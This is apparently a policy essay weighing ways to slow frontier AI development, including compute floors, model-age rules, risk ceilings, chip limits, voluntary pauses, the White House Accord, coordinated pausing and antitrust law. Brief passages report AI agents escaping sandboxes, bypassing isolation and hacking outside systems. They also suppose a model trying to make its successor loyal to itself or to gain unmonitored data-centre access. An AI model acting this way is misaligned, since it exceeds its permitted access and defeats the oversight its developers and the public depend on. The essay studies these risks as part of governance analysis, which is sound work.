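A bigger drawback is that safety research also needs compute. Bostrom's argument for a pause at the right moment depends on researchers being able to study the system they want to make safe, but a complete pause would stop many of their experiments. The project would like to exempt safety work but expects regulators to have trouble distinguishing it from capability research, which is a good reason to treat the pause as a stopgap. A company without enough customers would also have to leave some of its chips idle.

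A company that pauses voluntarily can fall behind its domestic rivals, which a pause covering every company would prevent. Constantin reports that in September, after an agent had escaped from a test environment, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models, which the company says it did "at a real competitive cost". A general pause would also leave a government little room to favour particular companies while it lasted, unless officials could grant exemptions or choose when it ended.

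### Floors for customers and safety research

The floors would let research continue on a much smaller scale. A hypothetical company with 100 units of compute might now use 45 to serve customers, 5 for safety research and 50 for capability research, which includes training, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Regulators would need the real figures, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how frontier companies allocate compute.

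| Use of compute | Before | During a pause | Under the floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving outside customers | 45 | 100 | 70 |
| Safety research | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Capability research | 50 | 0 | 5 |

Safety research often improves capabilities too, so the company would effectively have more than 5 units of capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 safety units would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5 units of capability research, making the effective total 10 units, a fifth of what the company used before. Nobody has measured this spillover. If half of the safety work contributed to capabilities, the effective total would be 17.5 units.

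A fivefold cut in compute would slow progress by less than a factor of five, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first and would still find ideas that need little compute. The project added the floors to its own forecasting model, assuming that they took effect once AI had fully automated software engineering. In the model, most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability, when the project thinks time is least valuable. That result depends on the project's assumptions about how AI progress works, and no company has tried such a rule.

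Because the floors are percentages, the amount of capability research they permit would grow with the company. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the effective 10 units would become 50 in about two years. The floors would still restrict the company's research, since without them it would be using about 250 units by then, but it would be doing as much capability research as it did just before the floors took effect. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure capabilities directly and adjust the floors, which could correct for this growth if officials acted quickly enough.

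Companies could try to get around the inference floor by doing research through their customers. A company could sell inference to a friendly firm, which would run the model on practice problems, grade the results and sell them back as training data. The company could also train on its customers' conversations. The project would ban both practices, though this would somewhat hurt companies that now learn from how people use their products. Regulators would also need a good unit of measurement, because if they only counted chips, a company could serve its customers with old ones and keep the newest for research.

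A government could use compute rules to punish a company it disliked even if they applied to all frontier companies equally, because equal percentages can impose very unequal burdens. The AI Futures Project is too optimistic in arguing that equal application would prevent this. A company with a popular chatbot might already use most of its compute for customers, while a newer one might have to sell inference at a loss. A government that knew each company's figures could choose a floor that its favourite already met. Secret exemptions, however, would be relatively easy to expose, because compute records would show whether a company had met the percentages.

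Fist and Khan's plan would restrict only the riskiest automated research, so it would spare harmless capability research, which the floors would limit along with everything else. But a regulator would then have to identify the dangerous research inside each company, and identifying the safety research is already hard.

### Publication in place of a definition of safety

A company that has to use a quarter of its compute for safety research has a reason to count other work as safety research. A regulator could check each project, but the company knows far more about its work than the regulator, and much research serves both safety and commercial purposes. A better way to make models follow instructions, for example, makes them safer and easier to sell. The AI Futures Project would avoid disputes over what counts as safety research by requiring companies to publish what they do with this compute.

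Suppose a company is tempted to use its 25 safety units to find a cheaper way to train models. Keeping the method secret would give it a lead over its competitors. If it had to publish, they could use the method without paying for the research, so the company would have much less reason to use that compute for capability research. Auditors could check that the company published the work without first deciding whether it was safety or capability research.

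Publishing a capability improvement would remove the developer's private advantage, but it would also speed up every other company, including foreign ones outside the rule. A company could also meet the requirement with published research that was harmless but useless. Mowshowitz finds a minimum for alignment and safety work appealing but expects "obvious problems pinning down what that means". Publication makes it less important to define that work exactly, though someone would still have to judge whether the research was worth doing.

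Requiring too much openness could make safety research worse. If a company had to publish all the code and outputs from its safety experiments, it might exclude its most advanced systems to protect its secrets. Researchers would learn less about the models that matter most by experimenting on older ones.

The AI Futures Project would therefore start the floor at about 5%, which would do little harm even if all of it effectively went to capabilities. Companies would publish their results and code, with agreed exceptions such as code that revealed a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to approve further redactions. The auditors would have complete records of the work and make sure that any capability advance became public. If the arrangement produced safety progress without too much capability progress, the floor could rise to 25%.

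Alternatively, the project suggests that auditors could keep the research confidential, check that it concerned safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its best models. Regulators would then adjust the floor to allow for the spillover. This would protect trade secrets better, but it would rely on the kind of judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

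A small minimum requirement for published research looks like the best of these measures to try early. Under a 5% requirement, the company with 100 units would publish work it already does. The project recommends testing a minimum of 5 to 20% now. Even a modest trial would produce some evidence about the spillover, the least certain number in the project's calculation.

### Older models for AI research

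The model-age rule restricts which AI systems may help with research, but not how a company divides its compute. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons double two and a half times in nine months, so if the best models had a horizon of 27 hours, the models old enough to help with research would have horizons of a little under five hours. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the best models' horizons would be 32 times as long as those of the permitted models. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November is a very mild version of this rule. At the 3.6-month rate, it shortens the available horizon by less than a tenth.

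The rule sets a minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop in AI research, whereas the most extreme growth that Ord analysed requires the cycles to keep getting shorter. Progress would continue, because people would keep working and companies could run many copies of older models, but a model could not start improving its successor on the day it finished training.

In the AI Futures Project's model, AI progresses faster under this rule than under the floors when it is less capable, and more slowly when it is more capable. That fits the project's preference for gaining time late in an intelligence explosion. The rule also has the largest effect in the model when AI would otherwise improve fastest. People who doubt that AI can rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to have little effect, so it may be easier to agree on than a limit that restricts every company from the first day.

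A limit on the pace of development would probably also change who gets access to new models first. Companies now use a new model for their own AI research before selling it to the public, but under a limit they could sell it months before using it for that research. Outsiders would then have time to find problems with the model, but also to misuse it.

Developers could most easily evade the rule by disputing when training ended. A reader raised this objection in a comment on the AI Futures Project's post, and it is serious because developers keep improving models after pretraining. If every update restarted the nine months, a company could hardly fix a fault in a permitted model without losing the use of it. But if updates never restarted the period, a company could greatly improve an old model and still count its training as having ended on the original date. A workable rule would have to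 define how much additional training, or how large a gain in capability, makes a new model.

Auditors would also have to decide what counts as assisting AI research. For example, a new model might write software for a company's product team, and the company's researchers might later find that software useful. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify such cases. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Without the exceptions, developers might have to use old models to monitor much more capable new ones, which would be a serious drawback of the simpler rule.

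The same reader worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment. Public release would provide some of that feedback, but customers' requests may not reveal how a model behaves when helping to build another model. Controlled trials could test this if the rule allowed them.

A rule that sets the same waiting period for every company gives a hostile government little room to single out particular companies. Most of the discretion would lie in the exceptions, because a government could accept one company's claim that it was doing safety research and reject another's. Publishing those decisions would make unequal treatment easier to challenge.

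The project also considered limiting research to models below a fixed score on a capability test, whatever their age. The score would not rise as the frontier advanced, so the restriction would tighten every month. The project thinks a single country could sustain this limit only if the score were fairly high.

### A ceiling on risk

The pause, the floors and the model-age rule would slow a careful company as much as a reckless one, but a risk ceiling would let the careful company go faster. Each company would present a safety case for its planned work, and independent assessors with employee-level access would use that case to estimate the risk of an irreversible AI takeover.

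The estimate has to cover future events because regulators could not learn from a takeover and try again. A good safety case would therefore include plans for foreseeable surprises. The AI Futures Project's examples are a training run that produces a more capable model than expected and a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to its company's data centre. The company would also have to convince the assessors that its managers would follow the plans.

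Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model instead of to people. Slowing down would probably help, but the company should first withdraw the model from use and find out what went wrong. A compute floor gives it no extra reason to do that, while a risk ceiling would stop it from continuing until the risk had fallen. The ceiling would also give companies a reason to choose safer methods that reduce performance, such as avoiding long chains of reasoning that people cannot interpret. Several companies might agree to use safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient, because doing so would lower each company's assessed risk.

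The project's illustrative limit is an average risk of 1% a month for each company. If three companies run that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one takeover is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{3\times 18}=1-0.99^{54}\approx 0.42$$

Each of the 54 company-months has a 99% chance of passing without a takeover, so the chance that all of them do is about 58%, and the chance of a takeover is about 42%. This assumes that the companies' risks are independent. If all three companies had the same flaw and would fail together, the chance of a takeover would be about 17%, the same as for one company.

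The length of the period matters as much as the monthly risk. In the AI Futures Project's example, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work takes 18 months at full speed. Regulation that slowed companies down would lengthen that period. If the companies still ran a 1% risk every month, the total over 30 months would be about 60%. To keep it at 42%, they would have to reduce the monthly risk to about 0.6%. Slowing down improves safety only if it lowers the monthly risk enough to make up for the extra months, so the government would need to limit total risk as well as monthly risk.

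A risk of 1% a month is about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which the project uses for comparison. The failure would also be far worse than a plane crash. Yet the project thinks even 1% a month might be extremely hard to achieve. A 42% allowance would seem absurd to someone who believes the risk of full-speed development is a few per cent. Someone who accepts the project's estimate of 75% might ask why the government should allow development to continue at all.

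Small errors in the monthly risk assessments would produce large errors in the total. If the assessors reported 1% when the true figure was 2%, the total over 18 months would be 66%, not the 42% implied by their assessment. No existing method can reliably distinguish those two monthly risks. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. A late definition, such as the death of more than a billion people, might apply only after governments had lost the ability to respond. An earlier one, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre, would be more useful but harder to agree on.

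This weakness makes the ceiling the easiest of the four measures for a company to influence. The company could argue persistently for more favourable assumptions, without having to hide chips or alter a model's date. It could also focus on reducing its risk over the next few months and neglect long-term alignment research, because that research would do little to improve its current assessment. Combining the ceiling with a floor for published safety research would reduce that neglect.

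A government could abuse the ceiling by choosing pessimistic assessors for a company it wanted to punish and optimistic ones for a company it favoured. The public might have little evidence to judge the result by, as with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

Mowshowitz is more interested in safety cases than in the AI Futures Project's other options, even though safety cases are harder to implement. The project also considers a risk ceiling the best system in principle, but warns that a badly run ceiling could displace rules that are harder to manipulate. Until assessors can justify their numbers, it would be safer to use their estimates to tighten a floor or a model-age rule than to relax either.

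### Limiting the supply of chips

A government could also limit how many AI chips companies acquire. This would affect a much larger part of the economy, because companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers. A company short of chips might protect its research and serve fewer customers, which is the opposite of what the floors are meant to achieve.

Growth in compute may slow even without such a limit. Epoch AI estimates that each further tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. On past trends, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. Epoch AI says training runs could keep growing quickly in the meantime, because the delay mainly affects a company's total compute and the company can use a larger share of that for its biggest run.

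Better algorithms would offset much of a limit on chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that they make a given amount of compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. If OpenAI's stock of compute also grows 2.2-fold a year, its effective compute grows about 7.7-fold. With the stock frozen, effective compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Their improvement would probably slow, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks pretraining loss is a better basis for pacing than compute, because efficiency gains seem to account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

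Less compute should nevertheless delay more capable systems. The forecasting paper found that within two downloadable model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, time horizons rose steadily with training compute on logarithmic scales. It uses this relationship to model how much a slowdown in compute would delay longer horizons. Its dates depend on assumptions about future spending and algorithms, but the relationship itself gives some reason to think a chip limit would work.

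Governments could check large chip purchases more easily than the purpose of each calculation, although companies could buy through intermediaries or build abroad. A chip limit therefore looks more useful for preventing hidden growth in compute than for controlling what companies do with the compute they already have. Officials could abuse licences for political ends by approving one company's order and delaying another's.

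### Limiting the rate of capability gain

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period. The limit would apply whether the improvement came from more compute, better algorithms or more reinforcement learning. Suppose a regulator allowed a gain of one point a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company whose new model scored six points above its last permitted one would have to wait six months before using or releasing it. At that rate, the 6.9-point gap between Anthropic's best unreleased and best public models in November would mean a wait of about seven months.

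The main weakness of a limit on capability gains is that nobody knows the exact size of a gain until the model exists. By then the model may be dangerous to test and vulnerable to theft. A company could train cautiously and measure capability along the way, but a later stage of training might still produce a jump. An overall score could also hide a large gain in one area, such as hacking, so the regulator would need separate limits for the most dangerous abilities.

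A generous limit could restrict very little if AI progress stayed close to its current pace. Mowshowitz reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed the July letter on pacing, says he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation expects full automation of AI research to produce gains as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least once a day. Gains of that size now take three to six months, by his estimate. If the limit allowed one a month, progress could still be three to six times as fast as now, but about 30 times slower than Hammond expects.

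Fist and Khan make a similar point with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that marked a large jump in hacking ability. A limit that ruled out daily jumps of that size would still allow much faster progress than today's. Such a limit is therefore attractive as insurance against an intelligence explosion, but it would do nothing about models that are already dangerous at the current pace.

If every company could gain only one point a month, those behind could never catch the leader. Regulators could avoid this, and leave less room for favouritism, by setting one maximum score for all companies and raising it on a published schedule. A company below the maximum could improve as fast as it liked until it reached it.

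## What AI companies can promise, alone or together

AI companies could adopt many of these limits without waiting for a legislature. A company can make a unilateral promise, which holds whatever its competitors do, or a conditional promise, which takes effect only if they accept the same limit. Several companies can also make an agreement that binds them all. A unilateral promise is the easiest to make, but it puts the company at a disadvantage to competitors that have promised nothing. An agreement reduces that disadvantage, but it may be illegal in the United States.

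### Safety frameworks

Companies make most of their unilateral promises in safety frameworks, which consist largely of if-then commitments. The company promises that if a model reaches a stated level of capability, it will apply certain safeguards before going further. For example, if tests suggested that a model could substantially help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, the company would have to secure the model against theft and block dangerous requests before releasing it. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to hold the model back or stop training it.

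People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still accept the same commitment. Those who think the threshold is ten years away expect the commitment to require very little of them until then, and a company that expects to reach it soon has a reason to start on the safeguards early.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for help with biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards the policy required. The commitment worked, but this was an easy case because the safeguards were ready.

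A framework is less dependable when obeying it would mean stopping, because the company usually sets the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the policy. In *Coordinated pausing* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2023), Alaga and Schuett warn that developers may, deliberately or not, run tests in ways that keep their models below the threshold. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though the experts did not have to say how dangerous that was.

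In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense if competitors were pressing ahead. In June an essay from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, made this argument more fully. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's view that a pause by one company would change who was in front without creating the missing public deliberation. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone might be less safe.

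This is a good argument against a long pause by one company among several close competitors. It is weaker against a short pause, especially by a company that has a lead. Every developer can also make this argument, because, as Felstead points out, each may believe that it is more careful than the others. The change also left outsiders unable to hold Anthropic to a promise to stop, and such a promise is most useful when the company would rather continue.

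On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signatories were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so the total does not measure support for a pause. The statement is right that Anthropic is helping to create the danger the company describes. Whether stopping alone would reduce that danger depends on what Anthropic's competitors would do, which the number of signatures does not show.

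### Anthropic's conditional offer

In its June essay, Anthropic said it expected that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and systems existed to verify it. A meaningful pause, in the company's view, would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

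An offer like this can help, because a company is more likely to slow down if it thinks others will too. But Anthropic wrote only that it "expected" to slow down, and the systems it wanted for checking compliance did not exist. Until they do, Anthropic gives up nothing by making the offer. It could make the offer firmer by naming the competitors it thinks must take part and the evidence it would accept from them. It could also offer to match smaller steps that are already easy to check, such as a delay of a few weeks before training a new model.

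Anthropic's chief executive has since sounded less willing to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, called for slower development and for laws to enforce it. However, Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei also described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise is also conditional, but its condition is a change in the company's own beliefs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. For the promise to constrain Anthropic, the company would have to say what evidence would change its mind.

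### Pauses that companies chose for themselves

Companies have sometimes slowed down without having promised to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models again in September. According to BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*, the company said it would resume only after adding more safety measures. Experts who spoke to the Russian outlet doubted that OpenAI would give its competitors time to catch up, and thought the announcement might be partly public relations.

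新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its 30 November essay on common limits, used the September pause as an example of a growing problem: it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to the same standards. OpenAI did not quantify what it lost by pausing. By November it had an internal model that was better at predicting text than any it had released, so the pause does not seem to have held it back for long.

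On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the adjustable values a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

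At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks. The delay probably set Anthropic back by less than that, because it could keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. But Anthropic did not give outsiders a test for judging that progress.

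These episodes are evidence that leading companies will accept some commercial cost for safety, even with competitors close behind. They are only weak evidence that a company would accept a much longer pause, because the companies chose the timing and could resume when they liked.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's name for AI. (Some reports list Elon Musk's company as xAI, its AI business.) The accord calls for four layers of control and audit, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. It originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, after meeting the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says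 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Layer | What it should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
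| Outside auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers training as well as deployment, so in principle it applies to the internal models that most AI laws don't cover. It also commits the companies to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but it imposes no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

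Companies could meet most of the deadlines without becoming much safer. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. OpenAI had controls when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the model responsible bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. An outside auditor might have found that weakness, but a company can hire an auditor by the end of December and give it very little access. Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

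None of the four layers limits how capable a model can become, or how quickly. The accord's main value may be in preparing for later rules. If every company has an audit team and a board committee, a regulator will know whom to question, and a legislature could make both compulsory. The accord acknowledges that laws or regulations might eventually make sense.

### Who could stop a training run

A few engineers can stop a training run, and they usually lose little work because developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains. The harder problem is deciding who may order a stop when the chief executive would rather continue.

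A board committee of the kind the accord describes would be well suited to investigating a pattern of failures, but less useful in an emergency if it met only once a quarter. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which means they would grow by nearly 80% between quarterly meetings. The committee also depends on what managers tell it, so giving the outside auditor a direct line to the board is one of the accord's better features.

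Some boards have more power over releases than over training. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained terms that let a safety committee of the company's nonprofit parent halt the release of a model, even one within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI might still be able to train that model further or use it for research. An equivalent power over training would have to cover internal use explicitly.

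A board's formal authority may also fail when the board needs it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. A board that tried to stop a training run against the wishes of management and investors could face similar pressure, although the OpenAI dispute was not about stopping one.

Executives may know about a danger and still not act on it. Basu recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In such a case, another channel for reporting concerns to the same executives would achieve little. Somebody else needs the power to stop the work, at least long enough to investigate.

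A company could let a senior safety officer who reports to the board stop any training run for up to two weeks, and only the board committee could end the stop early. The company would have to tell its outside evaluator about each stop, so that managers could not quietly discourage the officer from using the power. A false alarm would cause little disruption if the company had planned other work for its chips. Alaga and Schuett pass on advice to plan such work and to avoid promising customers a release date.

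Financial pressure makes a longer stop harder. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, and its new shareholders will expect a return. Anthropic has some legal room to put safety first because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. It also warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects such decisions to be harder with public shareholders.

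### Why promises are hard to keep alone

Even a company with a determined board faces a collective action problem. All developers might prefer that everyone slow down, but each may be better off continuing, whatever the others do. A company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping, while its competitors share in any gain in safety and can take its customers.

The problem grows with the number of companies. Suppose each of the accord's six signatories had a 90% chance of keeping a promise to pause. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all six kept it would be

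$$0.9^{6}\approx 0.53$$

In practice, the companies' decisions would affect one another. A company would be more likely to cheat if it suspected a competitor of cheating, and less likely if it could see the others complying. Verification therefore matters even to companies that sincerely want to pause.

At a staff meeting in September 2026, Altman raised the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the companies might struggle to agree. They would need to settle the terms of any such arrangement before one of them discovered a dangerous model.

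### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett designed a scheme of this kind. It has five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to any that are already in use, and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
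4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, ideally with someone outside the company overseeing the work.
5. Developers resume when the models reach an agreed safety threshold.

The scheme pauses only work related to an identified danger, so it should be less disruptive than a general moratorium. It also gives researchers time with the model they need to study. Because one company's failure can stop the others, each has a reason to share safety research with its competitors.

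Those advantages depend on definitions that the paper leaves open. Developers would have to decide in advance which models count as "similar", perhaps by their size, design or training data. They would also need a danger threshold high enough to make pauses rare but low enough to catch a serious threat. Alaga and Schuett suggest stricter requirements for ending a pause than for avoiding one, such as having the model pass a larger and more varied set of tests.

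They compare four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has authority:

| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | Other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
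| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the version closest to current practice. Developers publish test results and the public presses them to respond, so nobody has to negotiate a contract or pass a law. But public pressure can fade or become political, and one developer that ignores it could still cause severe harm. Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version to this one.

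Under a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. A company could still break the contract and pay the penalty, so the penalty would have to be large. If a company expected to gain $2 billion by cheating and had a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. Alaga and Schuett suggest linking penalties to revenue. They doubt that developers would sign such a contract and object that it would leave a matter of public safety in private hands.

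"Coordinated Pausing" argues that a mutual auditor best balances usefulness against what companies might accept. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests all their models to the same standard. If one model fails, the auditor tells every developer to pause and later decides when they can resume. In 2023 only one organisation, now called METR, seemed able to fill this role. More could do so now, but a single auditor with the power to stop the whole industry would be under great pressure.

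Letting several auditors share the work would reduce that pressure but make it harder to agree on a common danger threshold. It might also let a company that was behind use a failed test to stop the leader. A leader could also exaggerate a danger to hold back its competitors. Whoever controls the trigger should therefore have no stake in which company is ahead, and outside researchers should be able to examine the tests.

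The auditor would also have to confirm that the company later used the same model the auditor had tested. OpenAI, for example, released a different version of GPT-4 from the one outsiders had tested. Auditors could compare cryptographic hashes of the two models, which are short codes that change if the model changes. But even a harmless update would change the hash, so the company would need a new test or an agreed exception for each update.

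Required pausing puts the scheme into law. An outside auditor runs the tests, and the developer must report a failure to a regulator. The regulator alerts the other companies, supervises the investigation and can impose fines. This version is the hardest to evade and the only one in which a democratic government takes part in the decision. Alaga and Schuett want governments to adopt it eventually, but they worry that legislation takes too long and that companies will lobby to weaken it.

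The mutual auditor looks more practical now than it did in 2023. METR staff already work as embedded evaluators at Anthropic, and all six signatories of the accord have agreed to hire an auditor or evaluator. If they chose the same one, or several that used the same tests, they would have most of what the proposal requires. They would still have to promise to pause when another company's model fails, and that promise would introduce the legal risk.

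### How US antitrust law applies

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrict competition, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means the companies cannot defend them by showing they had good reasons.

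An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example of a per se illegal agreement. A coordinated pause takes that form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn such limits because they are so likely to harm competition. The Court still applied the rule of reason, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules. AI companies could not easily make this argument, because they already sell their products without an agreement to pause.

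Companies that agreed to a pause might still lose under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession. A company that defended a pause by saying that competition in AI was too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

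The engineers banned competitive bids on all projects, including harmless ones, whereas a coordinated pause would begin only after a model had failed a test. The possible harm from AI is also far greater, and would fall largely on people who had never bought the product. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently for these reasons. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the litigation itself, which could last for years and bring class actions and triple damages.

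The legal risk differs sharply between the four versions of coordinated pausing:

- **Voluntary pausing** carries little risk. Section 1 applies to agreements, and a company that stops on its own has not made one. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses are in this category. A public offer to pause if others do is less clear, since a plaintiff could argue that a competitor accepted the offer by stopping. Each company would be safer if it had recorded its own reasons for the decision.
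- **A pausing agreement** carries the most risk, because the contract itself would be evidence of a limit on output. The common limits on perplexity that OpenAI has proposed could raise the same problem if developers formally agreed to them.
- **A mutual auditor** is easier to defend, since the developers sign no contract with one another. However, one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, and a court could decide that the separate contracts amounted to a single agreement.
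- **Required pausing** largely avoids the problem, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its competitors.

The central difficulty, as Felstead points out, is that the features that would make a pause effective would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed. An effective pause needs firm commitments, notice of failed tests, verification and penalties for cheating. If companies removed these to reduce the legal risk, they would be left with something close to voluntary pausing.

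Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not antitrust experts, suggest some precautions. Developers could make their commitments separately, without discussing them beforehand. A company that found a dangerous capability could warn others about it without mentioning its plans to pause, or pass the warning through an auditor. The companies should not exchange commercially sensitive information or retaliate against a developer that refuses to take part. These precautions would protect the sharing of safety information better than they would protect a pause, which directly involves the companies' plans.

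The White House Accord probably creates little antitrust risk of its own, because hiring auditors and setting up board committees does not limit output. But it would be little help to companies that went further and agreed to pause, because it imposes no legal duty and they could not argue that they were only obeying the law.

### Guidance, exemption or compulsion

Federal agencies could act fastest. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several commenters have asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. The agencies could issue new guidelines explaining when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. That would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue, so guidance is best suited to low-risk cooperation, such as sharing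 test results or using the same auditor.

An antitrust exemption passed by Congress could give much stronger protection. Amodei has asked for one, and Alaga and Schuett note that other industries have received exemptions on matters of public importance. Felstead argues against a general exemption for AI companies, because the industry is already concentrated and ordinary collusion could pass for safety work. A narrow exemption could cover only pauses that follow a model's failure on an independent auditor's test. It could require companies to notify a regulator, and it could exclude discussions of prices or customers and expire unless Congress renewed it.

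An exemption would allow companies to cooperate without requiring them to. A developer could refuse to join and gain customers while the others paused, so the collective action problem would remain. The exemption would be most valuable if all the leading companies already wanted to slow down and only the law was stopping them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for common rules, but neither has committed to the terms of a shared pause.

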